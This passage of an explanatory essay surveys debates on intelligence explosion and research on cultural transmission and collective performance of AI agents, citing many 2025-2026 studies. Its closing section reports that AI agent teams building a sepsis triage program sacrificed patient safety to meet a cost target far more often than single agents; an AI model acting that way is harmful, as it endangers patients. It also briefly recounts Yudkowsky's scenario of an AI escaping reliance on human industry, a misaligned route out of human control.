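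The other limit is that an AI can inherit far more of what people have written than any person can. Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A reader of the same forum post describes these models as dependent on the internet's stored culture, and suspects that someone who tried to build one in 1950, even with the right code and computers, would have had too little text to make it do much. This supports Chollet's second premise, that ability depends on what civilization has stored. It also weakens his fourth, because an AI can start with much of that store already inside it. But text doesn't contain everything, and knowing about a thing isn't always enough to make it, as when the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks for decades but couldn't build one.

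### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought that Chollet needed a general principle that no single agent can get much further on a problem civilization has already worked hard on. He offered two counterexamples. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, although people had studied chess for centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, is the better example. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any human, whereas no person could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters.

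These programs refute the general principle, and AlphaGo Zero also shows that stored human knowledge isn't always necessary. However, people wrote both programs and made the chips they ran on. The programs surpassed civilization at playing games, but neither could build a better game-playing program. Yudkowsky asked why designing AI should be any different from playing chess.

Go differs from AI research partly because it takes place entirely inside the computer. The rules are exact, a game takes little time, and the program always learns who won. An AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works, and may still be unsure whether the result is better in the ways that matter. But AI research needs no patients or telescopes, and programs can score many of its results automatically. It is probably harder to automate than Go but easier than most other sciences,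 and by 2026 AI systems were doing enough of it to provide more direct evidence than any game could.

Yudkowsky also argued that human groups combine their intelligence poorly, so a machine might need far less than the total brainpower of the people it competes with. His example was Kasparov's win over the World Team, whose moves were chosen by thousands of voters. The match is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a few dozen people did most of the team's analysis. Experiments in which groups fail to beat their best member support the argument better.

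Chollet's idea of civilization has more to do with books and tools, which carry knowledge between people who never meet, than with group discussion, where people lose much of what they know when they try to pool it. A civilization may waste most of its brainpower in any given year and still accumulate far more knowledge than one mind could. An AI has to build on that knowledge to do better, so its training matters more to the argument than the inefficiency of group discussion.

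### Whether the chimpanzee gap can happen again

Yudkowsky's favourite test of Chollet's argument was to apply it to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's abilities also depend on its body and surroundings, and no chimpanzee, however gifted, has built a rocket. Yet humans, with better brains, went to the Moon, so any argument that concludes from such facts that better brains add little must be flawed.

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), replied that the comparison misleads people about where human power came from. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, for instance, so individual humans aren't better at everything. He thinks the most important differences are that people use symbolic language to develop complex ideas and improve on the technology of earlier generations. He calls these steps from zero to one. Future minds may refine physics or harvest more energy, but they can't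 repeat the step from having no physics to having some. The steps also took place mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, so they are weak evidence of what a better brain would do alone.

The cultural part of this history is well supported. According to the forum discussion, our species is about 200,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for most of our existence we had nothing like our present power. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that live among people don't learn physics. Early humans already had brains that could sustain language and cumulative culture once these developed. This difference between individual human and chimpanzee minds was necessary, although its effects took a very long time to appear.

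That delay may not happen again. Early humans had to create nearly all their knowledge, but a child born today can learn the basics of physics in less than twenty years. An AI with a new mental advantage could likewise apply it immediately to everything people have written down.

It is also unclear whether there are other steps from zero to one. The forum post points out that chimpanzees are probably smarter than leopards but do not dominate them, so a modest lead in intelligence is not always decisive. Humans may have crossed a threshold, and one commenter suggests that another above it could be the ability to live indefinitely and copy oneself. No animal or person can do that, so it might qualify by Vinding's own standard.

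Vinding also used chess to question the idea that all humans are crowded together near the bottom of a long scale of intelligence. An early beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and perfect play would be rated about 3,600 by one estimate. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner on this scale. Computers also needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Kasparov.

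This suggests that machines may take a while to pass through the human range, as Jebari and Lundborg expected, though AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. The small gap at the top is less reassuring. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2%, so the world champion would lose almost every game. Chess also has a ceiling, which is perfect play, and it is unclear whether science or engineering has one near the human level.

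### Experiments, hardware and energy

The fifth premise, that progress is linear, is wrong as Chollet stated it. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which grows exponentially. At 3% a year, it would double about every 23 years. Barak also thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use its results, such as faster computers, to do more science. But exponential growth is not an explosion in Good's sense, since people in an economy that doubles every 23 years keep improving their tools and still have decades to adjust.

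Yudkowsky conceded more on science, where Chollet had claimed that physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress had not accelerated, but blamed bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hinder a single unified agent. The cause may instead be that discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, which would slow an AI down too. Neither had a good way to measure progress in physics, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

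Chollet's claim about bottlenecks is the part of his argument that holds up. If one part of a system improves, other parts will still limit the whole system. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research by at most a factor of 5, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up by a factor of only 50. He still considered a factor of 50 enough to worry about.

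His second guess depends on how much of the research is thinking. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project's time thinking and 20% waiting for experiments to run. If they think a thousand times as fast, the thinking takes almost no time but the waiting remains, so the project finishes about five times as fast. To finish 50 times as fast, they would have to cut the waiting to about 2% of the original project time. Faster thinkers might do this by choosing smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected, but only if small experiments can answer the same questions.

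Copying an AI doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. Ten thousand extra researchers have ten thousand times as many ideas to test, but they share the same computers. More computers require chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Vinding's million agents would face the same shortage.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligent agents would find ways around such obstacles, much as the world economy has kept growing without running out of wheat. In his extreme example, an AI designs proteins to specification and uses them to build molecular machinery, so it no longer needs human industry. AI systems have since designed working proteins, but laboratories run by people still make and test them. An AI could also improve software to get more out of existing chips without waiting for a factory. For gains beyond that, even an AI that did all its own research would depend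 on society for hardware and electricity until machines could supply those too.

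## AI models as carriers of human culture, 2022 to 2026

AI depends on society for knowledge as well as hardware and electricity. Developers train a language model on the writing of millions of people, which supplies most of the model's knowledge. Training produces a single set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model responds to any text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have run many copies of popular models at once. The copies of a model have the same parameters, but each normally has access only to its own conversation.

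It is hard to say whether a language model is an individual. It could be seen as one mind because it has a single set of parameters, or as many minds with the same training because each conversation runs without access to the others. It may also be no new mind at all, but a new way to consult the people who wrote its training text.

### Models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues for the last of these views. People have always depended on ways to store and spread what others know, such as writing, print and libraries. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

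People also depend on social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into something simple enough to act on. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and factories use less copper, though their managers may never hear about the flood. The price is a lossy summary, meaning that nobody can recover all the underlying facts from it.

Farrell and colleagues see a language model as a similar summary of human writing, but one that users can also rearrange, for example by turning a plain argument into verse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi develop this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They note that researchers with enough access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to particular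 sources and their authors.

According to Farrell and colleagues, people mistake AI models for minds because they find it easier to think about characters than about large institutions, and they often talk about markets and states as if they were people. A real intelligent agent perceives a changing world, acts on it, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. In early 2025, Farrell and colleagues thought AI was very far from doing this and that making language models larger would not help.

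### Results nobody had written down

AI has since produced results that were not in its training data. Genewein and colleagues list several, including faster ways to multiply matrices, a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum computing, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a computer-checked AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve, is false. Many published results had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have assumed it too.

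Farrell and colleagues could answer that social technologies also produce new information. No trader knows what the price of copper should be before the market sets it. The researchers also expected language models to reveal patterns that no person had noticed, so new results alone don't refute their view. It matters more whether AI can do the things they reserved for intelligent agents.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested AI agents in 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, two lamps indicate how to set two dials, and everything stops if the agent takes too long after pressing a button. The names of things were random made-up words, so agents could not recall the rules from training. Without help, agents nearly always failed at first, but those that remembered several attempts worked out many of the rules by building a model of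 the world and revising it with evidence.

Evidence that AI sets its own goals is weaker, since people posed the famous mathematical problems on Genewein and colleagues' list. Farrell and colleagues are right that most of a model's knowledge comes from people, but this does not prevent it from also being an agent, since a scientist gets most of her knowledge from other people too.

James Evans, one of the four, later took a different position. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree that language models carry human culture, but they think reasoning is always social, even inside one model. Their main evidence is an experiment that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on.

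### Debates inside one model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) noticed that these chains of thought often read like an argument between several people, and asked whether this helped the models reason.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models not trained to reason. They used another AI model to check the responses for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. After accounting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of its ordinary counterpart, and 21 points more likely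 to contain changes of perspective. On one chemistry problem, the checking model identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions, but only one in the ordinary model's.

To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and in debates with two speakers it attributed 82% of the text to the right one. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many voices the judge would find in the notes of one person who kept changing her mind.

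Conversational reasoning might also accompany good reasoning without causing it. To test this, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They first used a program to break this activity into 32,768 recurring patterns, called features. Then, while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, they strengthened one feature that is active on words expressing surprise, such as "Oh!". The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

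Strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model also wrote more questions to itself and checked its results more often. This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features gave accuracy only about 4 points higher than strengthening random features of other kinds. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems specific to the surprise feature, which may simply prompt the model to recheck its work.

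In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it questioned and contradicted itself more, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Models that had first studied examples of dialogue learned faster than those that had studied monologues. After 40 training steps, one model was right 38% of the time if it had studied dialogue and 28% if it had studied monologues. However, the original model, which had studied neither, eventually caught up with the version that had studied dialogue.

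### A society or a style of writing?

Evans and colleagues say that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. Kim and colleagues are more cautious and take no position on whether the model contains a group or is one mind imagining a group. A person working alone can also write "Wait, that can't be right," so such phrases don't by themselves show that a model contains a group.

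To show that the voices amount to a society, researchers would need to find lasting differences between them inside the model. If the sceptic in the chemistry example is a distinct member, the same internal activity should recur whenever that voice appears. Suppressing that activity should remove the sceptic's checks but leave the other voices' abilities intact. Mistakes should also be less alike across voices than across one voice's repeated attempts at a problem. And a debate should outperform a monologue of the same length with as much checking. Kim and colleagues' example monologue moves steadily towards its answer, so their dialogues may have helped by training the model to check its own reasoning.

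Even then, this society would be unusual because all its members read the same text. Unlike the people in the evacuation puzzle, none of them could contribute a fact that the others lacked.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar inside four models. It identified patterns of internal activity for eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and checked whether the active pattern matched the role that a paragraph seemed to play. In two of the models, ranking the roles by how common they were gave better matches than the internal activity did. The eight patterns overlapped so much that they amounted to two to four independent ones, and they did not clearly predict correct answers better than random patterns did.

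When the researchers strengthened or weakened particular roles at particular stages of an answer, three models improved slightly, but the fourth's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. These roles differ from the personalities that Kim and colleagues studied, so the result doesn't rule out a society inside the model. But it shows that text can look like the work of several specialists even when the model shows little sign of containing them.

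### How people and machines pass on knowledge

Separate copies of an AI model can share knowledge in ways that people can't. This table is based on the advantages of digital intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe.

| What passes between individuals | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one individual knows | Nobody can copy it; students relearn part of it over years | An exact copy, including memories |
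| Experience | Descriptions and demonstrations | Full recordings that others can replay; identical models can also pool what they learn in training |
| Written knowledge | A book takes hours to read | Several books take seconds |

In Henrich's equation, most learners fall short of the person they copy. An exact copy of an AI keeps all of the original's skill, so one stored copy can preserve that skill indefinitely. But exact copying also removes the lucky variations that let some learners surpass their teacher. In Henrich's terms, *a* (the usual loss) and *b* (the spread among learners) are both zero, so copying alone never changes the skill, and any improvement has to come from what the copies do afterwards.

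Shared recordings have limits too, because watching someone else act may not be enough to learn what causes what, as Genewein and colleagues note. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look very ill, but the records don't mention how ill the patients looked. An AI that studies the records might conclude that the drug makes people worse.

Genewein and colleagues expect the culture of superintelligent AI systems to eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people have to compress what they know into speech or writing. At present, however, AI agents also pass on much of what they learn as text, because their parameters usually stay fixed while they work.

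### Do AI agents build on one another's work?

Liu measured how much knowledge is lost this way. In one condition, a single agent played a world eight times (eight "lives") and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space for all the rules. With a good note written by the designers, the weakest model reached the goal in 96% of lives, compared with 0.6% without one.

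All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four lives. Depending on the model, between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was not passed on through the notes.

Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Changing agents did not cause the loss, since successors that received the full record did as well as the single agent. When each writer could read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest, at least for the stronger models.

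For example, suppose a rule becomes clear only to someone who compares three observations, one from each of the first three lives. None looks important alone, so each agent has a 50% chance of including any one of them in her note. The third agent has all three only if the first was included in two notes and the second in one, which happens one time in eight. An agent with the full record always has all three.

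Liu based the experiment on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people learned new video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each person had two lives and each AI agent had one, so the results don't show that people are better at passing on knowledge.

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AgentGA*, describe a system in which a new agent can start with a copy of an earlier agent's files, including its code and records of failed attempts. They tested it on 16 data-science competitions and measured the average share of human teams it beat.

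| How the agents worked | Human teams beaten |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone for a long time | 61.2% |
| Many agents, each starting from scratch | 67.3% |
| Many agents, most starting from earlier agents' files | 71.1% |

Inheritance was associated with about 4 points of the improvement, and repeated fresh starts with about 6. Tan and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of inheritance, but the table suggests that repeated fresh starts can help as much as building on earlier work, perhaps because a single agent gets stuck on its first idea.

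*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) reports an experiment in which training changed the models themselves. Four small models solved problems, mostly in mathematics, and checked one another's answers. The system stored a solution only if all the other models approved it, then trained the models on the stored solutions. Over repeated rounds, their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, ending 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best solo-learning method Zhuang tested.

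Checking mattered most. The four models' average rose from 41.5% to 54.8% with the full system, but fell to 37.8% when they learned from unchecked answers. Unanimous approval is a strict filter if the checkers make different mistakes. If three checkers each wrongly approve 30% of bad solutions, 2.7% get through when their mistakes are independent, compared with 30% when they all make the same mistakes.

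Not every chain improves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on one model, did not reliably increase with a second, and decreased with a third. These changes might not reflect which strategies succeeded, because a model may tend to rewrite any strategy in a particular direction.

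*TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world with no set task. They lived for a limited time, had to find food, and could leave texts for others to use or alter. Later agents modified some of these texts, producing branching families. This resembles cumulative culture, but a text can become longer or more elaborate without becoming more useful. The mathematics problems and competitions are better tests because they measure improvement.

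Agents also have to choose to share. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would. Muthukrishna, who worked with Henrich on the knot-tying experiment, was a co-author. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden formulas, and each copy could test only eight inputs per formula. If they tested different inputs and shared the results, each would have 40 observations per formula instead of eight. The instructions mentioned a message board but did not ask the agents to use it.

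Three Anthropic models posted nothing, and only three of the 13 models improved much with the board. Google's Argon 4 gained the most, rising from 0.629 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0.5. In further tests with five models, those that learned from others posted more when the agents had more formulas in common, and least when each agent could test the most inputs. Theories of human social learning predict similar patterns, because other people's information is most valuable when it is relevant and hard to get alone.

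### Whether variety survives

Farrell and colleagues worried that language models could make culture more uniform. Models are trained to be accurate on average, so they tend to do best in common situations and worst in rare or new ones. If people and later models learn from the output of current models, unusual ideas may become even rarer.

How fast this happens depends on how strongly a model favours common answers. Suppose 90% of texts recommend one method and 10% another. A model that reproduces these proportions leaves the rarer method's share at 10%. If the model instead favours the common answer as sharply as the ants in the double-bridge formula favoured the stronger trail, with h = 2, the odds against the rarer method rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and its share falls to 1.2%. If the next model learns only from that output and favours the common answer just as sharply, the share falls to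 about 0.02%. Developers often run models at a "low temperature", a setting that favours likely words in much the same way.

Real AI models also learn from new human writing and from experiments, which can bring rare ideas back. Checking can also help if it rewards unusual methods that work. But a chain of learners can lose variety even if no learner prefers common answers. Liu cites mathematical models in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output, and the chain drifts towards what the learners expected from the start.

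Zhuang found that a mixed group of models improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of similar size, as expected if different models catch different mistakes. However, the weaker models gained the most, so some of the advantage may have come from their learning from stronger ones instead of from greater variety.

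## Groups of AI agents compared with single agents, 2023 to 2026

Zhuang's group mixed four different models, but many teams of AI agents consist of copies of one model. The best-member test is easy for these teams to pass. If the copies are equally good, the best member is no better than the average one, so a team that beats a single copy has also beaten its best member. But the team has done several times as much work as the single copy, so the equal-resources test, which gives one copy the same amount of computing as the whole team, is more informative.

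### Debate and voting

In 2023 researchers popularized two ways to improve a model's answers by running it several times. In self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question repeatedly and takes the most common answer. In debate, several copies of the model answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Other researchers gave agents roles such as programmer and reviewer and had them write software together. Many of these methods did better than one model answering once, but their inventors often didn't compare them with anything else.

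Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to see how much of the groups' advantage remains under a fairer comparison. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than several independent answers combined without discussion. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups were ahead only 26% of the time and trailed by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the average may understate how well groups perform across the field as a whole.

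He also ran his own debate among five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on difficult exam questions. After three rounds, the debaters were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 independent answers was right 58.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and used about 30% fewer tokens because the voters did not have to read one another's messages. The debaters' agreement was misleading, because they ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

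A simple model from the same paper explains why debate can help a weak group and harm a strong one. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

Accuracy stops changing when p = a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it moves towards two thirds wherever it starts. A group that is right 50% of the time rises to 55% after one round, while a group that is right 80% of the time falls to 76%. Real agents also consider how many others disagree with them, which this model leaves out.

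### Which tasks gain from a group

The largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025), tested nine models on six kinds of task. Single agents and groups had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. There were four kinds of group: agents working separately, agents discussing the task as equals, agents under a coordinator, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some discussion among the other agents.

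| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Relative change, best group | Relative change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (equals) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (equals) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
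| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, the change was −0.3%. The figures for the best group are also slightly too favorable, because nobody would know beforehand which of the four kinds to choose.

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, may take only three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft. Groups of agents split these steps into separate jobs, including checking an inventory that every agent could already see. They used much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could have done alone.

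Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that groups tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it does better. This matches the debate model with a crossing point of 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But each combination had only 20 problems, and the statistical effect behind the rule was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same task. Office tasks are an exception to the rule in the table.

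Chance would also tend to produce such a pattern even if groups made no difference. If a single agent does badly on 20 problems by bad luck, a group that is no better will probably score higher, making it look as if the group helped a weak agent. Yang and Shi avoided this problem in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) by measuring each model's ability on separate tasks. They tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another AI model playing the customer. The AI team had one agent that talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy.

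The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons, trailing by 28 points on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. These results partly reflect the poor design of this particular team. The agent in charge planned without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. Still, a single agent avoids such misunderstandings because it doesn't have to pass orders to another agent.

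### Many agents or one stronger agent

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a general argument for the single agent. If three agents summarize some documents and a fourth answers a question from the summaries, one agent with all the documents could write the same summaries and give the same answer. Its best possible performance is therefore at least as good as the team's. The paper makes an exception for cases where models lose track of details in long or cluttered texts. An agent that can't make good use of 500 pages may do worse than five agents with 100 pages each.

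*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines when a fixed budget is better spent on many agents than on one stronger agent. The answer depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with a larger budget. A simplified calculation, using the formula for correlated errors from the Galton's ox example, illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose an agent's average squared error halves whenever its budget is quadrupled, so that error is proportional to 1/√budget. If n agents split the budget equally, each has an error √n times as large as one agent with the whole budget. Averaging their estimates then multiplies the error by r + (1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between their errors. The group's error, relative to the single agent's, is

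√n × (r + (1 − r)/n)

| Agents sharing the budget | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 5.05 |

If the agents' errors are independent, more agents are always better. With a correlation of 0.1, nine agents do best, and a hundred do worse than one. With a correlation of 0.5, splitting the budget among several agents never helps. Copies of one model have the same training and often read the same prompt, so their errors are likely to be substantially correlated.

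Correlated actions can also make a group perform worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents who each chose between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When all nine saw the same number as a cue, 17 of 24 groups sent everyone to A and finished six jobs, and the other seven groups did worse. The researchers then redistributed the same numbers so that each member of a group saw a different one. Almost the same share of agents chose A overall, but nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs.

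Mixing different models is another way to get different errors, but it has helped less than hoped. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with another small model, their errors became less correlated, but their vote became only 0.3 points more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' web research task, mixed groups under a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than groups using only the stronger model. As in Page's identity, variety doesn't help much if it comes from adding less accurate members.

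Larger groups also must spend more of their budget on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that a single agent takes about 7 turns to complete a task, six agents take 69 and ten take 157. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent can use about 670 tokens per turn, but a group of ten can use only about 30, barely enough for a sentence or two. The estimates for larger groups are extrapolations, since most of the groups studied had three or four members. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though this measures token use and not the quality of the websites.

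### A society of two million agents

All these groups had a task and a structure that researchers gave them. In the *Superminds Test*, published in April 2026, Li and colleagues asked whether collective intelligence would appear without either. They studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. By their definition, a group is collectively intelligent if

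g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone on problem x, and g is what the group achieves when its members interact as described by I. This is the strict best-member test. The researchers could not test two million agents one by one, so they represented the best member with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two leading models that many of the agents ran on.

They posted problems through accounts that looked like ordinary agents and waited for replies. There were three levels of test:

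| What the agents had to do | Posts | Posts with no reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions; GPT-5.2 alone got 7.0% and Claude 15.7% |
| Solve simple sums whose facts were spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 12 replies attempted a solution and 11 were right |
| Read a number and post the next one in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were right |

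MoltBook clearly failed the test, mostly because questions went unanswered. The results on simple sums suggest that agents could combine facts from different comments when they tried. On the 35 hard questions that did get comments, discussion produced three correct answers, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude. These numbers are too small to show much about how well the agents reason together. Nobody had asked the agents to solve anything, and a town's residents might do no better with exam questions pinned to a noticeboard. The experiment does show that putting many capable agents in one place is not enough to make them work together.

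*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) offers an explanation for the silence on MoltBook. In their data, 93.5% of posts had no replies. Discussions with several participants often consisted of one very active agent addressing an audience that seldom took part in other discussions. Lu, Meng and colleagues argue that groups need discussions among several equal participants, and that MoltBook has too few.

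Their measure, the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score, compares how active the members of a discussion are across the whole network. If dᵢ is the number of discussions that member i takes part in, the score for a discussion with k members is

1 − (sum of |dᵢ − dⱼ| over all pairs) / (2 × number of pairs × average d)

If three members take part in ten discussions each, every difference is zero and the score is 1. If one takes part in 100 and the other two in one each, the differences add up to 198, the average is 34, and the score is 1 − 198/204 = 0.03. MoltBook's average was 0.413, compared with 0.691 for people talking face to face at a conference. For people on Reddit it was 0.524, so part of the gap probably comes from how online forums work. The score also doesn't measure whether members pay attention to one another, so three equally active agents who ignore one another would score 1.

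To test whether structure causes the problem, Lu and colleagues simulated a new habit spreading among 100 agents. When agents met in groups of three, almost nobody had the habit at the end if 5% had it at the start, but it spread to 97% if 15% did. When agents met only in pairs, a start of 5% was enough for the habit to reach 91%, so small numbers of early adopters did far better without group discussion. The researchers also used different rules for pairs and groups. In a pair, an agent could pick up the habit from one contact, while in a group most of the other members had to have it already. The simulations show that structure and rules together can decide whether a habit spreads, but they are weak evidence that MoltBook needs more group discussion.

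The researchers then put 22 real models into pairs, groups of three or five, and groups dominated by one agent. The structural scores hardly varied between models, as expected, because the experimenters chose who talked to whom. The outcomes varied enormously, which shows that structure isn't the only thing that matters. Some models almost never adopted a proposed rule for discussion, while others almost always did.

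### Why agreement is not intelligence

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether agents adopt a common habit, not whether they solve problems. They regard adopting a common habit as a precondition for solving problems. That may be right, but agents can easily agree without knowing anything. In an experiment published in Science Advances in 2026, about 1,000 AI agents drifted into agreement on a meaningless choice.

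If agents have to choose between two made-up words and each tends to pick the more popular one, a small lead that arises by chance will grow until they all use the same word. A chance lead grew in the same way when ants chose between two equally long branches of a bridge. If one of the words is the right answer to a question and the agents have no idea which, they will still all agree, but on the wrong word half the time.

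A shared convention is useful when everyone needs to do the same thing, such as drive on the left. But the process that produces conventions can also produce prejudice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which groups of agents developed strong biases even though each agent was unbiased when tested alone.

### When nobody takes responsibility

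Lee and colleagues distinguish a society, whose members pursue their own aims, from a "coordinated hive-mind" built to finish one project. In late 2026, two studies found serious failures in both kinds of group.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching at least 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost per patient to at least $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to miss.

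Teams of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed patients' safety much more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from how the same model behaved alone or in a team on another task. The teams were not necessarily worse programmers, because a program that misses more cases also saves more money, but they made a choice that the same model would usually not have made alone.

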